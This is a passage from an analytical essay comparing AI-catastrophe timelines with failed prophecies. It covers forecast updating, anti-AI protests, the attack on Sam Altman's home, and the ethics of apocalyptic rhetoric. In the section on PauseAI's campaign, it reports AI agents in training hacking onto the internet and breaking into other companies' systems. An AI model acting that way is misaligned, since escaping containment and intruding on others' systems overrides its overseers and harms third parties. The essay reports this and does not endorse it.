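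The METR report is a serious exception to this openness. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying that it could help competitors. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Kelly found that believers cope better with a failed prophecy if it came from a shared source rather than one person's revelation. A public benchmark works like a shared source, because anyone can reread it and correct the calculation. A redacted report is closer to revelation, although four researchers wrote this one and other companies can publish figures to compare with it, as OpenAI soon did. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI's data were richer than METR's and showed only a small increase in its rate of progress.

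AI forecasts also differ from dated prophecies in giving probabilities, though these can be as arbitrary as dates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe as high as 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who puts the chance at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone giving such numbers is "just making a wild guess". Hussein Abbass, a computing professor, calls them "absolutely unscientific". Even a guess is useful, though, if the forecaster leaves room to be wrong. The choices of Camping's followers implied that they were at least 98.6% sure of his date, whereas the AI Futures team's 35% to 65% leaves a good chance that 2027 will end without AGI.

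No single leader's reputation depends on the forecasts, either. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were four years apart. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, shares most of the team's fears but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely endorses METR's findings but argues that people are reading too much into them. He says the report is about how fast AI can automate AI research and provides no evidence that such systems would go on to master everything else. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Cotra commented on the Redwood post that gave Anthropic's date a 6% chance. These forecasters are a small group, but they disagree in public and read each other's objections.

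Finally, the forecasters want people to prevent the danger. In November the AI Futures Project called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. This distinguishes them from Camping, who thought nobody could stop the end, but not from the many religious groups that tried to avert a catastrophe, including Aum in its early years. This difference is also the least reassuring, because in Billet and colleagues' survey, people who felt they had some influence over the end were more supportive of extreme action.

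### If 2027 passes quietly

A forecaster can work out in advance how much her forecast should change if a year passes without AGI. Suppose she gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2030. If 2027 ends without it, her chance of AGI by the end of 2030 drops from 50% to about 33% (25 ÷ 75).

Her median has now moved past 2030, and a newspaper could truthfully report that she has delayed her date. But the new figure follows from her old ones, so she has not had to rescue a failed belief. The probability she gives to AGI arriving between 2028 and 2030 has risen from 25% to 33%, because it can no longer arrive before 2028.

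She may also be unsure which theory of AI progress is correct. Suppose she puts 50% on a fast model, which gives a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, and 50% on a slow one, which gives 10%. The chance of no AGI by then is 40% under the fast model and 90% under the slow one. If none arrives, her belief in the fast model should fall from 50% to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%, which is a substantial drop but far from a refutation.

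The result depends heavily on how much probability the fast model gave to 2027, and also on how sure she was of that model to begin with. If it had been a prophecy that gave 99% to 2027, the same quiet year would have cut her belief in it from 50% to about 1% (0.01 ÷ 0.91). Someone who starts out 95% confident in the 60% model should still be 89% confident in it in January 2028. So if 2027 is quiet and people still expect AGI soon, that alone won't show that they are explaining away a failure, as Martin's followers did. We would need to know what they had said beforehand.

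Real forecasters will also learn a lot during 2027, and a year of rapid progress that stops just short of AGI should affect their forecasts differently from a year of stagnation. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project blog, another year of evidence normally reduces uncertainty, but uncertainty can grow if AGI starts to look further away, because the probability then spreads over more years.

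### An event without an agreed definition

Festinger and his colleagues required a prediction specific enough to fail clearly, as when everyone in Dorothy Martin's house could see that no flood had come. AI forecasts often don't meet this standard, since people who name the same year may expect different events. Mowshowitz lists several, including a system with particular abilities, visible effects on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and the death of everyone. Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, a book excerpt, argues that people have abused the term AGI "past the point of usefulness".

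Some of the definitions are precise but hard to check from outside. One depends on whether a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI, a choice it may never have to make. Others are vague as well as hard to check. In November Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. One person asked in reply what would follow if humanity had already lost control three months earlier. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" pointed out that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

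A date can therefore pass without agreement that the forecast failed. In January 2028 one person may say that the forecast for 2027 was wrong, and another that the decisive step took place inside a laboratory. That would resemble Hiram Edson's claim that Christ had moved to another room in heaven on the predicted day, except that company records might eventually settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the problem by having its own panel vote on whether the event has happened. This gives a clear answer, though the panel could take years to recognise the event.

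The condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down creates a similar difficulty. If governments pause development in 2027 and no superhuman researcher appears, the AI Futures Project can fairly say that its forecast was never tested. Martin's group said something similar when it claimed to have persuaded God to call off the flood. But the forecasters stated their condition in advance, and outsiders can usually see whether companies have stopped training new systems. Disputes would be more likely over small delays. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, and the November forecast doesn't define how long a halt must last to count as "substantial".

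### Forecasts that partly come true

Research on failed prophecy deals with events that didn't happen. Forecasts about AI can come true, and many people who doubted forecasts of fast progress have had to revise their views. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

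His own record shows the size of the errors. In August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. He was more bullish than most, but AI had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

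Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and other selections give less dramatic results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. The worst miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasts were 20 points too low. Most forecasters also expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right.

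*AI 2027* has a similarly mixed record. In the story, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, and by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But the story has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. After the first grading, the blog Second Thoughts noted that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the story predicted for that point. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the story and the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening.

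In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates two predictions that people often treat as one, that AI would improve very fast and that it would transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly been right, but that the growth, job losses and upheaval in daily life expected under the second have not yet happened. Both sides of the debate can therefore find evidence for what they already believe.

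An accurate prediction supports a theory only to the extent that rival theories gave the result a lower probability. If the fast model gave a result a 90% chance and the slow model gave it 60%, the result should raise someone's belief in the fast model from 50% to 60%. If the slow model gave it only 10%, that belief should rise to 90%. The progress in mathematics is strong evidence against slow models that ruled it out, but much weaker evidence against the view of someone like Tadepalli, who accepts that AI may soon become superhuman at AI research but doubts that it will match top experts at everything else.

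Someone who took *AI 2027* seriously when it appeared has seen several of its early steps come true roughly on time, while the step that would matter most is still ahead. Studies of religious movements offer little guidance on how people behave in this position. Sayo Kitamura's prophecy of Japan's defeat also came true, but the catastrophe was over by then. When Neal Chase took credit for predicting the 1993 bombing in New York, his sect had already lived through more than a decade of failed dates.

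## What people who expect AI catastrophe soon have done

Most people who expect an AI catastrophe within a few years seem to have broken no law because of that belief. Some have changed jobs or joined a campaign. A few have deliberately committed minor offences, and prosecutors accuse one man of trying to kill the head of an AI company. That case has had far more attention than anything else these people have done, but we can learn little from it about the effect of a near deadline unless we also look at what everyone else did.

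### Work, study and savings

Private decisions are probably the most common response and the hardest to count, because people don't have to say why they left a job or stopped paying into a pension. The visible cases are people who made the danger their work. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes how Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, went from a wild animal welfare think tank to running PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic. Neither case shows how much a near date mattered, since someone who expected the danger in 2060 might also devote a career to it.

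Most forecasts give people little reason to stop saving. If someone accepts a 10% risk of extinction over the next ten years, the lower end of what Evan Hubinger suggested, money she saves for 2036 has a 90% chance of being useful to her. That is like losing about 1% of it a year (1 − 0.9^0.1), which is as much as some pension funds charge in fees. If she put the risk at 50%, the loss would be nearly 7% a year, and she would have a good case for spending more now. These calculations leave out futures in which people survive but AI makes savings worthless or much more valuable. Harold Camping's followers, by contrast, were almost certain that money would be worthless within a month.

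Short AI timelines affect decisions about study more than decisions about saving. A student who begins a four-year degree in 2026 and expects AI to overtake human experts by 2030 has to ask what the degree will be good for when she gets it. But that worry is as much about work as about catastrophe, so a student who drops out over AI may not expect a catastrophe.

### Campaigning in a hurry

PauseAI, the movement from which Elmore's organisation grew, began in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023 and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It now has chapters around the world but has had only about $600,000 in funding since it started. In the week of the attack on Sam Altman's home, Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress.

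Urgency can make people campaign harder without making them break the law. After Coxon resigned in September 2026, a forum post called *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything* urged readers to spend the next few days doing nothing but contacting journalists and policymakers, joining protests and speaking out in public. The rush was because public interest in AI safety had suddenly grown and might not last, so someone who expected catastrophe in 2040 would have had nearly the same reason to hurry.

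The effect of a short horizon depends partly on whether people think anyone is listening. A burst of public interest can make violence look less useful to someone who thinks time is short. In the earlier example, seizing a building had a 25% chance of success, which was better than a lawful campaign's chance over two years. If public interest raised the campaign's chance to 30% for the coming year, the campaign would be the better choice even for someone who expected to have only that year.

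### Chaining the doors at OpenAI

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted PauseAI to use civil disobedience. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out". In 2024 Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI, which planned to block the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, accept arrest and then repeat the blockade. Its members would plead necessity at trial, and they hoped that if this defense succeeded, they could continue the blockades legally.

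On 22 February 2025, members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. When they refused, officers cited them and cut the chain.

The necessity defense excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm, such as breaking into a cabin to survive a blizzard. In California, the defendant must broadly have acted in an emergency, reasonably believed that the act was necessary to prevent significant harm, and had no adequate legal alternative. A disaster thirty years away is hardly an emergency, and it leaves time for legal alternatives such as elections, lawsuits and new laws. A defendant who fears AI therefore has a practical reason to tell the court that catastrophe is close.

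She would have to show both that the catastrophe was near and that the blockade could reasonably be expected to help. If chaining a door stops a company's work for only a morning, the catastrophe is just as near afterward.

Stop AI's argument about extinction was a poor fit for this defence, because being nearly certain of a disaster does little to establish an emergency if the disaster has no date. In 2024 the group put the chance that AGI would cause human extinction above 99%, but one of its organisers explained that this was a claim about the long run. The organiser thought it made no sense to expect AGI within a year, but that anyone who did expect it should start acting. The group seems to have seen the problem, since it planned to tell the court about imminent harms from AI besides extinction.

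The first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco was Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* describes her reasons for the blockade, which included Altman's remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us". Her lawyer intended to argue necessity and wanted Altman to give evidence. A member of Stop AI's defence team had served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre in November 2025, but the court quashed it the next month.

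A jury convicted Kaufmyn in June 2026 of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, according to the SF District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS*. Either the judge kept her necessity defence from the jurors or they heard it and were not persuaded.

She has since begun a 14-day sentence, according to the Human Rights Research Center's *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI*. Democracy Now! introduced her as probably the first person jailed for protesting AI development. That presumably means the first to serve a sentence, because Reichstadter had already gone to county jail in December 2025, accused of breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI.

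The idea that punishment seems smaller when catastrophe is near doesn't explain Kaufmyn's conduct. A two-week sentence would be over long before the catastrophe on almost anyone's forecast, and she had guessed she would get about 30 days. She told Gazetteer SF that she would accept the consequences and wanted mainly to get the message out. A trial gave her a small opportunity to do that. About 20 members came to the press conference before her first hearing, and Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that came in response to the group's emailed press release.

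Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters also put the protester himself at risk. He wanted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him and call for an end to the technology's development. He stopped after 30 days without a reply, when he felt his body beginning to shut down.

### The lockdown of November 2025

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. Goldman reports that callers had told the police that Kirchner, a 27-year-old co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people". The public evidence for the threat is what those callers said. No attack followed, and Kirchner disappeared.

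Earlier, Kirchner had allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of Stop AI's leaders, during a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI later said that it had removed both founders in 2025, though Gazetteer SF still described Reichstadter as affiliated with the group when Kaufmyn's trial began. At her press conference, Kaufmyn asked Kirchner on the livestream to get in touch, saying that people were worried about him.

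The episode is weak evidence about timelines, because Kirchner has given no public account of what he intended or how long he thought humanity had. The quarrel and his break with the group are much better documented than any deadline, and they resemble the religious cases in which the danger grew out of a dispute among members.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) gives the FBI's account of the events of 10 April 2026. At about 3.37 a.m., Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco. The bottle set fire to the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security guards that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary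 devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a three-part document.

Moreno-Gama had been in the city for some days. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he checked into a hotel near Union Square on 6 April and that a young woman phoned two days later to request a late checkout for him. Police were trying to identify her and suspected that she might have helped him, but the call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

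He faces federal and state charges. The federal charges are possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes incendiary devices, and attempting to destroy property with explosives. The first carries up to 10 years in prison and the second up to 20. The state charges include attempted murder and attempted arson, with penalties from 19 years to life. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, said the defendant had been advocating peaceful measures against the danger of AI, acted in a mental health crisis and did not want to harm anyone. His parents said he had never hurt anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems.

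The latest details come from a hearing on 8 July, described in ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026). Ward said her client had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which allows treatment instead of prosecution, though the defence was not yet asking for it. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

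Two days after the firebombing, someone fired shots at Altman's home. Fortune (2026) counts this as a second attack, but the authorities attributed only the first to hatred of AI. Counting both as attacks by people afraid of extinction would double the total without any evidence of the motive for the second.

### Midnight without a year

Moreno-Gama left an unusual amount of writing for someone accused of such a crime, so readers can examine whether he named a date, said more loosely that time was running out, or wrote only that AI would kill everyone.

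The man reported to have firebombed Sam Altman's home wrote his best-known sentence on PauseAI's public Discord chat server on 3 December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Goldman quotes it, as does The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026), which adds that a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* confirms that he had joined about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and received one warning, over a message that moderators considered ambiguous. The quoted message therefore looks genuine, and it is plainly about time running out.

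The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses the Doomsday Clock to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself. The clock has stood within 17 minutes of midnight since 1947, but midnight doesn't stand for a particular date. Campaigners against AI were also using the image of midnight. Elmore appeared in a 2024 documentary called *Near Midnight in Suicide City*.

Garry's List, a polemical website, quotes an Instagram caption that reads "if we do nothing very soon we will die". Because the caption has no comma, it could mean that people will die very soon unless they act, or that they must act very soon to avoid dying later. The caption is urgent on either reading but gives no year.

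The longer pieces deal more with extinction and duty. A Substack newsletter in his name carried six long posts between January and March 2026. "A Eulogy for Man" complains that "a few insecure men at the top" have already made the choice for everyone, asks whether people should just lie back and let it happen, and praises the warrior who is willing to die and kill for his ideas. None of the passages that The Decoder reprints gives a date or argues that time is short. Garry's List quotes a January post that called extinction by AI "nearly certain", which is a claim about probability rather than timing. In April, an FBI agent told reporters that investigators still had work to do on the account (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

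The second part of the document that police took from Moreno-Gama is headed "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". The heading describes extinction as near, but again there is no year. In the first part, he gave a different motive for acting in person, writing that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example". He listed the names and addresses of people who run or invest in AI companies. The third part is a letter to Altman in case Altman survived, in which Moreno-Gama called survival "a sign from the divine".

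He wrote about time running out, but no published passage mentions 2027, 2030 or any other deadline. Villalobos quotes only what she needed to justify an arrest, so the complete document might contain a deadline. The available evidence suggests that he thought catastrophe was close but had no date in mind. That makes him more like the Jewish rebels who watched for signs of the end than the men who seized the mosque in Mecca on the first day of a century.

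### Who pushed him, and who held him back

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, blames the rhetoric of imminent extinction. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk about AI can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose", even when nobody calls for violence. She sees the lockdown at OpenAI as an earlier warning. PauseAI argues nearly the opposite, that without organised, peaceful movements, more desperate people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint.

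Both sides can cite Moreno-Gama's history. He spent two years around people who thought AI might kill everyone, which supports Weiss-Blatt's argument. But he also joined Stop AI's public forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" According to Stop AI, he was told firmly that it would, and he stopped posting there several months before the attack. So two groups that shared his fear told him that violence was unacceptable. The rebukes may have restrained him for a while, or cut him off from people who could have calmed him down.

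He had little formal connection to the campaigners. Garry's List says he held six "community roles" within PauseAI, but PauseAI says he had no role, took part in no campaigns and went to no events. Both statements could be accurate, since a role on Discord may be just a label on an account.

One man's case cannot test either theory. If alarming forecasts push some people toward violence and peaceful groups draw others away from it, court records will show only the people who turned violent. To measure the effect of the groups, researchers would need to follow frightened people who joined one and similar people who did not.

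### Anger that needs no deadline

News reports often group attacks linked to AI, though the motives can have little in common. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre in his district, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". A person can shoot at a councillor over a data centre without believing that AI will ever become powerful, let alone by 2030.

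Older attacks on technology show the same thing. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines from 1811, were defending their livelihoods. Theodore Kaczynski spent 17 years posting bombs to people he associated with modern technology, including computer scientists and geneticists. Hostility to technology can evidently sustain a slow campaign of violence, as a distant goal did for the Assassins.

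Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of violence related to AI as of April. If one appears, researchers will find its causes more easily by keeping separate counts for people angry about jobs, neighbours of data centres, general enemies of technology, and those who expect extinction. A timeline should matter mainly to the last group. Mauro Lubrano, who lectures at the University of Bath and wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, also warns against confusing groups that want to destroy technology with those that want to regulate or pause it.

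Most research on AI and terrorism asks how terrorists might use the technology. A newer argument, which builds on Lubrano's work, is that AI can itself create the grievances that lead to violence. These grievances can concern the economy, the power of states and institutions, or people's communities and identities. In each area, AI can do serious harm without anyone clearly having decided to do it. Someone may lose a job to an automated system or be refused benefits by an algorithm written months earlier. With nobody obvious to blame, people may target someone or something that represents the system, such as a chief executive, a councillor or a power substation. Violence becomes more likely when people have suffered real harm and think they have no legitimate way to put it right.

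This argument relies on the speed at which AI is changing society. It does not depend on a forecast or a deadline, although it includes the fear that AI threatens civilisation. But a short timeline could make legitimate remedies too slow to help, even if the law stays the same. For example, a treaty that takes six years to negotiate would come too late for someone who expects catastrophe in three.

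Moreno-Gama's writings fit part of this argument. He complained that others had already made the choice for humanity, as one would expect from someone who thinks lawful methods are closed. The part about lacking a clear culprit fits less well, because he thought he knew exactly who was responsible and carried their addresses. People who fear extinction can usually name the companies they blame, which may make them more likely than a displaced worker to target a particular person.

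The argument rests on historical comparisons, and nobody has yet tested it on a representative set of cases. It also implies that if police treated all opposition to AI as extremism, they would give critics another reason to think that legitimate methods are useless. The argument extends to disillusioned AI researchers, who might attack from inside a company. Coxon was a disillusioned researcher with a deadline, but he resigned and wrote about it.

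### What the timing of these cases can tell us

Many people now expect AI to become dangerous soon, and very few of them have been violent. Like the quiet start to the year 2000, this counts against the idea that expecting catastrophe soon has a large effect on violence, but it cannot rule out a small one.

Surveys such as Billet and colleagues' wouldn't settle the question either, because they measure what people endorse rather than what they do. If 1% of American adults told a pollster that violence against AI companies was justified, that would be about 2.5 million people. Even if a hundred of them later attacked someone, the other 99.996% would not have.

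AI timelines have shortened over the past few years and attacks have now begun, but this does not show that shorter timelines caused the attacks, because many other things changed in the same period. AI reached far more people, and AI companies became richer and better known. If the number of people who are very frightened of AI doubles while each one's chance of attacking somebody stays the same, attacks will also double. If timelines happen to shorten in the same years, they will appear to be responsible for the increase.

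Over shorter periods, the timing of these events doesn't closely match changes in the forecasts. In November 2025, the month of the lockdown at OpenAI, the AI Futures Project moved its AGI forecasts later. Moreno-Gama wrote about midnight a few weeks after that. Someone who followed those forecasts closely would have had more reason for urgency the previous spring. The team moved its dates earlier in April 2026, the month of the attack, but he had said four months before then that it was time to act. He may not have followed the forecasts at all, or he may have picked up a general sense of alarm that revisions of a year or two did not change.

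His mental health makes the case even harder to interpret. If the defence is right about the psychosis, he might have acted even without a belief about AI timelines, perhaps over some other danger, or illness might have made him feel compelled to act on a belief that many people hold calmly. Although his writings show what he feared, they can't show what he would have done without that fear. If the case goes to trial, prosecutors may produce his full document, which would at least show whether he had a year in mind.

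## Should forecasters and campaigners speak in dates?

Before the attack on Sam Altman's home, Daniel Moreno-Gama told reporters from the podcast *The Last Invention* that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". Jordyn Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, blames this outlook for the attack and asks technology executives to tone down their language. She argues that people who think an apocalypse is close will tolerate more risk, so they are more willing to support or commit extreme acts. Her other examples include Islamic State, white supremacists who want to speed up society's collapse, and the Zizians, a small group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat.

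Billet and colleagues' survey supports part of this, but it found only a correlation, and it measured what people endorse rather than what they do. Abrams chose cases that ended in violence, so those cases can't show how many people hear the same language and do nothing.

Most of the statements Abrams objects to contain no date. Altman told a Senate subcommittee that his industry could "cause significant harm to the world", and Elon Musk called AI a "fundamental existential risk". The closest to a deadline comes from a documentary trailer, in which someone says they know AI risk researchers who don't expect their children to reach high school. Abrams does want companies to be open about the dangers, and she approves of the Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a "sober, fact-based" discussion. A forecaster who writes "50% by 2030" and explains the reasoning behind it could meet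 that standard.

### The case for publishing an early date

Forecasters who publish early dates mostly say they believe them. In the comments below *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, a reader wondered whether the team behind *AI 2027* had picked a year close enough to scare people. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that he "honestly thought the timeline was that short". Another participant was unwilling to tell anyone to stay quiet about a very large risk that might arrive very soon.

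There is also a practical argument for giving early dates extra attention. Suppose a government needs three years to set up inspections of AI companies. It can wait until 2040 to start if dangerous AI arrives in 2045, but it has to start now if dangerous AI arrives in 2030. Even someone who thinks 2045 is more likely has a reason to prepare for 2030 first.

Staying silent could also leave officials with a date that is too late. Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with results and found that most people had expected too little of AI. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts now think superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027. If forecasters with early dates had kept them private to avoid alarming anyone, the public estimates would have been even later.

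The practical argument doesn't show how much attention early dates should get. One reader in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that forecasts of short timelines spread more easily than forecasts of long ones, whatever their merits, so they are unlikely to get the right amount of extra attention. Another participant, who defended raising the alarm, agreed that the coverage was lopsided and wanted to help write equally vivid scenarios with longer timelines.

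Urgency can also make forecasters less careful. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues published their update quickly "given the urgency of the topic". They warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions, and asked readers for corrections. Their warning was more candid than most forecasting, but a later correction would probably reach fewer people than a title about an intelligence explosion in 2027.

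### An endgame without a date

Campaigners can sound much more urgent than forecasters without naming a year. PauseAI's *Into the endgame* responds to events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when AI agents in training twice hacked their way onto the internet and broke into other companies' systems. It warns that people are likely to lose control of AI, or see a large-scale catastrophe, "with the next generation of AIs". It tells AI company employees to quit and blow the whistle because there is "NO TIME LEFT".

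The claim that no time is left gives no date that could pass and prove it wrong, but taken literally it is more extreme than any forecast for 2030. It would mean that a lawful campaign has no chance. Yet PauseAI also asks the public to write to their representatives, attend meetings and hand out flyers, which makes sense only if some time remains. Most readers will take the capital letters as emphasis, but the few who take the claim literally are a concern.

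PauseAI combines this language with a firm rule against violence. Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* calls the attacks on Altman and his home "morally wrong" and explains that PauseAI rejects personal attacks because they are unethical, whether or not they would help its cause. That objection still applies when time seems short, whereas someone who avoids violence only because lawful campaigning works better may reconsider when she thinks time is running out.

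The same article recognises that some people have lost faith in democracy, and it tells them that a pause is "entirely achievable". This may make lawful campaigning seem worthwhile to someone who has read *Into the endgame*. Researchers could test this by showing some people both messages and others only the alarming one, then comparing what each group thinks is justified.

### Who benefits from the warning

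Some critics of the industry think talk of doom helps to sell AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, writes that a technology able to wipe out civilisation can surely "handle some work emails". OpenAI and Anthropic were considering selling shares to the public, and he thinks their huge valuations require a very powerful product. Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, calls this "criti-hype", or exaggerated self-criticism that advertises the technology. He wrote the article for Pull The Plug, a nonviolent campaign against AI's harms.

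Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, is more concerned that the warnings push existing harms out of the news. In September 2026, several chief executives called for a slowdown, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She argues that talk of extinction lets them avoid answering for harm that is already happening.

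These arguments are about motives and effects, and a self-serving warning can still be true. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real. Lennard notes that AI shares had fallen during the wave of warnings, which would be unexpected if the warnings worked as advertising. The arguments also fit PauseAI poorly, since PauseAI wants to stop the companies from building their most powerful products. They do give readers a reason to be wary when a company names an early date, because investors can also take "by 2027" to mean that they won't have to wait long for returns.

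Campaigners could try to make their case without an early date. Marcus, who blames alarming forecasts for making AI companies more powerful, says that even 10 or 20 years is not a lot of time to prepare. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the case for AI safety "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks many people should be working on the problem even if AGI might be 30 years away. But it is hard to get people to act on a danger that distant, a difficulty climate campaigners have been arguing about for much longer.

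### Twelve years to save the climate

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published a report on 1.5°C of warming. It concluded that the world would probably reach that level between 2030 and 2052 if warming continued at its current rate. Headline writers turned this into a warning that humanity had 12 years to avoid catastrophe.

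*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how this happened. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent "dangerous" climate change, without saying how much warming was dangerous. They later settled on a temperature limit, at first 2°C. Scientists worked out how much carbon dioxide people could emit before reaching a given temperature, and then how long the remaining allowance would last. For 1.5°C, they estimated 12 to 34 years from 2018. Headlines reported only the 12 years, and presented the year when the temperature might pass a threshold as the last year when action would do any good.

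Asayama and colleagues grant that the deadline may have helped create a sense of urgency, and with it the youth climate movement, but they think it could backfire. Politicians who are about to miss a deadline may find ways to extend it, for example by allowing temperatures to exceed the limit temporarily. They might also cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which would give them more time without cutting emissions. A declared emergency could become an excuse for authoritarian government. Countdown clocks suggest a sudden collapse, but most damage from climate change is likely to be gradual or intermittent, so people may stop trusting climate scientists when the date passes without one.

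This is a commentary, and most of these dangers are its own predictions. Dierickx (2019), in *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?*, found the arguments fairly conservative and asked why anyone would object, when climate politics is already built around a temperature target. He has a point, because once governments have set a limit and scientists know the rate of warming, anyone can calculate when it will be reached. People can also postpone that date by cutting emissions.

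The 12-year deadline is still four years away, but other climate deadlines have already passed. In a 2017 essay called "Three years to safeguard our climate", seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote that if emissions were still rising or level after 2020, the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement would become "almost unattainable". Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) marked the essay's third anniversary with the question "Now what?" Anyone who had believed the essay had a reason to give up on those goals.

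Some activists lost hope, but that didn't always stop them. Diana Stuart interviewed members of Extinction Rebellion, a protest movement founded in Britain. One thought it was already too late, and another said that people who know how bad things are realise they "have nothing to lose". That closely resembles the argument that a near end weakens deterrents. Yet such movements became famous for civil disobedience and damage to property. Members of Just Stop Oil, a British group, attacked the frame of a Velázquez painting in 2023 and covered part of Stonehenge in orange powder in 2024. It is hard to say how much the deadline contributed, since many activists had also concluded that governments and international negotiations had failed them.

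There is less evidence about credibility. The commentator Andrew Doyle recalls that the ecologist Guy McPherson predicted there would be "no humans on Earth by 2026", and thinks such claims have left people too jaded to listen to warnings about AI. McPherson's prediction was far more extreme than the IPCC's, so a failed date may damage the credibility of people who didn't set it. But this is Doyle's impression of the public mood, which he hasn't measured.

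Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) has a longer list of disasters that were supposed to end civilisation, including nuclear war, pollution and overpopulation, and points out that civilisation has survived them all so far. It also says that readers should judge each prediction on its own reasoning. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every past forecast of it will look wrong to anyone able to check, however well founded it was. This doesn't excuse failed predictions of mass starvation or economic collapse, which would have left plenty of witnesses.

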